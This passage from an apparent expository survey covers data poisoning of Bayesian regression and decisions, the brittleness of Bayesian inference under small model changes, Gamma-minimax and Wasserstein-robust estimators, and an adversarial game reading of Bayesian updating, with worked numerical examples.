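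So few changes can matter this much only if some records are extreme. If the trial had two equal groups, shifting the difference between their averages by 11 would take a total change of about 91,000, or 4,500 per altered record, which is roughly a thousand times the estimated effect. The model assumed normal errors, so such records counted in full. A heavy-tailed likelihood would limit their influence, whether the attacker deletes or copies them. But profits may really be that unequal, and a policymaker who wants the average effect can't simply discount the most profitable firms.

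Carreau and colleagues also attacked a regression of house prices on 13 features, fitted to 404 records from Boston. Changing about 7% of the records lowered the posterior mean of the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8. The coefficient for a house's age hardly moved, so checking the other coefficients might not reveal the attack. The defender's prior favoured coefficients near zero, but the attack selected similar records when Carreau and colleagues gave her a different prior. They conclude that with ample data an attacker may need to know only the likelihood. This also suggests that changing the prior over parameters is a weak defence.

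Deleting duplicate records is not a reliable defence either, because real data sets often contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can restrict himself to deletions. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, show that he doesn't need to specify a whole target posterior. To change the defender's choice between two actions, the attacker only has to reverse the sign of the difference in their expected utilities. In the paper's experiments, deleting a handful of observations could change her decision. Naveiro et al. point out that a defender can use the same calculation to check how few records her decision depends on.

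### How far can a slightly wrong model mislead?

Even with genuine data, the prior and the model are partly guesses. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, asked how much the posterior can change if those guesses are slightly wrong. They measured how close two distributions are by total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, and by the weaker Prokhorov metric.

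Their theorem concerns data that the statistician records to within some precision $\delta$. It assumes that no distribution in her model concentrates on a point:

$$\lim_{\delta\to 0}\;\sup_{x,\,\theta}\;\Pr\big(|X-x|<\delta \,\big|\, \theta\big) = 0.$$

A normal model with known variance satisfies this condition. Suppose every distribution in the model can change by up to some amount $a$, however small. If the measurements are precise enough for that $a$, then for any chosen quantity, one permitted change moves the posterior mean as close as one likes to the largest value the original prior allowed, or beyond it. Another moves it to the smallest. The result holds for any data and any number of observations.

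Suppose 1,000 models are equally likely, and each gives probability 0.001 to the reading 0.500, recorded to three decimals. If a statistician observes that reading, each model's posterior probability stays at 0.1%. Now suppose 999 of the models had instead given that 0.001 to other readings. Each would have changed by only 0.001 in total variation, but the remaining model would be the only one that could have produced the data, so its posterior probability would be 100%. More readings wouldn't help, because one impossible reading rules out a model.

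The natural objection is that this notion of closeness is too permissive, because Bayes' rule compares the probabilities that models assign to the observed data, and total variation barely restricts those probabilities. The damaging change also depends on the data, so nobody could have specified it beforehand. Owhadi and colleagues reply that any analysis of the worst prior in a set depends on the data in this way, so dismissing their result for this reason would mean dismissing all such analyses.

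They also tried restricting the probability of the data. In their example, the statistician wants the probability that a variable between 0 and 1 exceeds $3/4$, and her prior fixes only the variable's expected mean, at $3/8$. Before she sees any data, the highest expected answer is $1/2$. If each model's probability for each of $n$ observations can differ from a reference value by a factor of at most $\gamma$, the highest posterior answer approaches

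$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-2n}}$$

as the measurements become more precise. With $\gamma = 1.1$ and 20 observations, this is 98%. If $\gamma = 1$, every model gives the data the same probability, so the answer is stable but the statistician learns nothing. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. However, the 98% requires the errors in all 20 probabilities to favour the same conclusion.

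The required precision is another reason for caution. For a prior that fixes the distribution of a variable's first $k$ moments, Owhadi and colleagues give a lower bound on the highest posterior value of its mean:

$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}.$$

This exceeds the prior value of $1/2$ only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00013 with one moment fixed, or about $10^{-29}$ with ten. Brittleness may set in at coarser precision, since this is only a lower bound, but the formula doesn't establish a problem for ordinary measurements when ten moments are fixed.

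Coarser measurements also help in the toy example. If the statistician records only one decimal and each model gives the reading probability 0.1, ruling out a model requires a change of 0.1. Coarsening the posterior uses a similar idea. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem applies more generally and does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods. So the theorem is a good reason not to use total variation to define a set of plausible models, but a weaker reason to distrust Bayesian inference as a whole.

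### Guarding against a set of priors

A defender who doesn't trust a single prior can choose a set $\Gamma$ of priors and minimise her largest average risk over it:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\;\max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\int R(\theta,\hat\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Statisticians call the solution Gamma-minimax. It is the Bayes estimator when $\Gamma$ contains one prior and the minimax estimator when $\Gamma$ contains every prior.

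In *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) let $\Gamma$ be the set of all priors within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a nominal prior. They measured this distance as the smallest root-mean-square move that turns one distribution into the other. They proved that if the nominal prior and the noise are normal, the least favourable prior in the set is also normal, and the best estimator is a linear function of the data plus a constant.

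In one dimension, the result needs little algebra. Let the nominal prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, and let $x$ equal $\theta$ plus normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance between two normal distributions with mean 0 is the difference between their standard deviations, so within a radius $\kappa$ the widest one has standard deviation $\tau+\kappa$. Its Bayes estimator is

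$$\hat\theta(x) = \frac{(\tau+\kappa)^2}{(\tau+\kappa)^2+\sigma^2}\;x.$$

The average risk of this estimator depends on the prior only through the mean of $\theta^2$, which is at most $(\tau+\kappa)^2$ for every prior in the set. So the widest normal prior is least favourable, and its Bayes estimator is Gamma-minimax.

With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the estimate is $0.5x$ at radius 0, $0.8x$ at radius 1 and $0.94x$ at radius 3. As the radius grows, it approaches the minimax estimate, $x$. At radius 1, the cautious estimator's largest average risk is 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the nominal Bayes estimator. If the nominal prior is right, the cautious estimator's average risk is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for the nominal Bayes estimator.

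This caution about the prior makes the defender rely more on the data. If an attacker has planted a single reading of 20, the nominal estimate is 10 and the cautious one is 16. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the defender place a second Wasserstein ball around the noise distribution. With radius 1 for both balls, the worst case doubles both standard deviations and she returns to the ordinary Bayes estimator, $0.5x$, though her guaranteed risk is now 2. If the noise is worse than she allowed for, a larger ball around the prior makes her estimate worse.

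The shape of the set of allowed distributions matters as much as its size. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that used the KL divergence to limit how far the joint distribution of $\theta$ and $x$ could depart from a normal distribution. Under that constraint, the nominal Bayes estimator stays optimal whatever the limit, so the defender gains nothing by adjusting the estimator.

### When every record is shifted

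A planted reading of 20 is easy to discount because it disagrees with the others. An attacker who shifts every record a little leaves no such sign. The sample mean is then still minimax, as already noted, and Chao and Dobriban also calculated its exact worst-case risk for root-mean-square shifts of up to $\epsilon$. If the attacker must shift all $n$ records by the same amount, the risk is $\epsilon^2+\sigma^2/n$. If he can coordinate different shifts after seeing all the records, it is

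$$\Big(\epsilon+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\Big)^2.$$

With 100 records, $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the risk is 0.01 without an attack, 0.02 under a common shift and 0.04 under coordinated shifts, where the attacker knows $\theta$ and doubles the sample mean's error. More data reduce all three risks, but under either attack the risk never falls below $\epsilon^2 = 0.01$.

The lower bounds come from joint priors on the parameter and the corruption. Suppose every record is shifted by the same amount, and the defender has a flat prior on $\theta$ and thinks shifts of $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ equally likely. The data inform her only about the sum of $\theta$ and the shift. Her posterior mean for $\theta$ is the sample mean, and her posterior variance is $\sigma^2/n+\epsilon^2$, which equals the minimax risk. (A flat prior is not a proper distribution, so Chao and Dobriban use a sequence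 of priors instead.) A heavy-tailed likelihood cannot help, because adding the same amount to every record moves its estimate by that amount too.

An informative prior over the parameter does help here, where the corruption looks just like a different parameter value, provided the prior is accurate. Suppose $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the common shift has the same distribution. With unlimited data, the defender learns their sum exactly and attributes half of it to $\theta$. Her average squared error is 0.005, half that of the sample mean.

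Allowing for small shifts can also change which estimator is best. For readings spread uniformly over an interval of length 1, the best estimate of the centre from clean data is the midpoint of the smallest and largest readings. With 100 readings, its risk is about 0.00005, compared with 0.0008 for the sample mean. But the midpoint depends on only two readings, so an attacker can concentrate on those. Under coordinated shifts, the bounds of Chao and Dobriban favour the sample mean once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.0024.

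### Bayesian updating as a game

Ordinary Bayesian updating also has an adversarial reading. Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, start from the same optimisation problem as the Gibbs posterior, minimising the expected loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The KL term is itself the solution of a maximisation:

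$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\max_h\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[h(\theta)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(\theta)}\big]\Big\}.$$

Substituting this gives a game in which the defender chooses the distribution $\rho$ and an adversary adds $h(\theta)$ to her loss. The prior determines the adversary's penalty for each $h$, which is larger for raising the loss at parameter values that are likely under the prior.

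Suppose two parameter values have equal prior probability and losses of 0 and 1. Their posterior probabilities are 73% and 27%. The adversary's best move is to add 0.38 to the smaller loss and subtract 0.62 from the larger, which makes both 0.38. The defender then has no reason to prefer either value, as with the constant-risk estimators of minimax theory.

This gives Bayesian updating a guarantee against an adversary who changes the loss as a function of $\theta$, but someone who poisons the data changes records instead. In the example with nine zeros and a planted 20, the defender wants a low loss on the nine genuine readings, which is the observed loss minus the planted reading's contribution. With a standard normal prior, the game guarantees that her average loss on those readings, measured as half the sum of squared errors, is at most 82.7. The actual value is 15.3, compared with 0.45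 without the planted reading.
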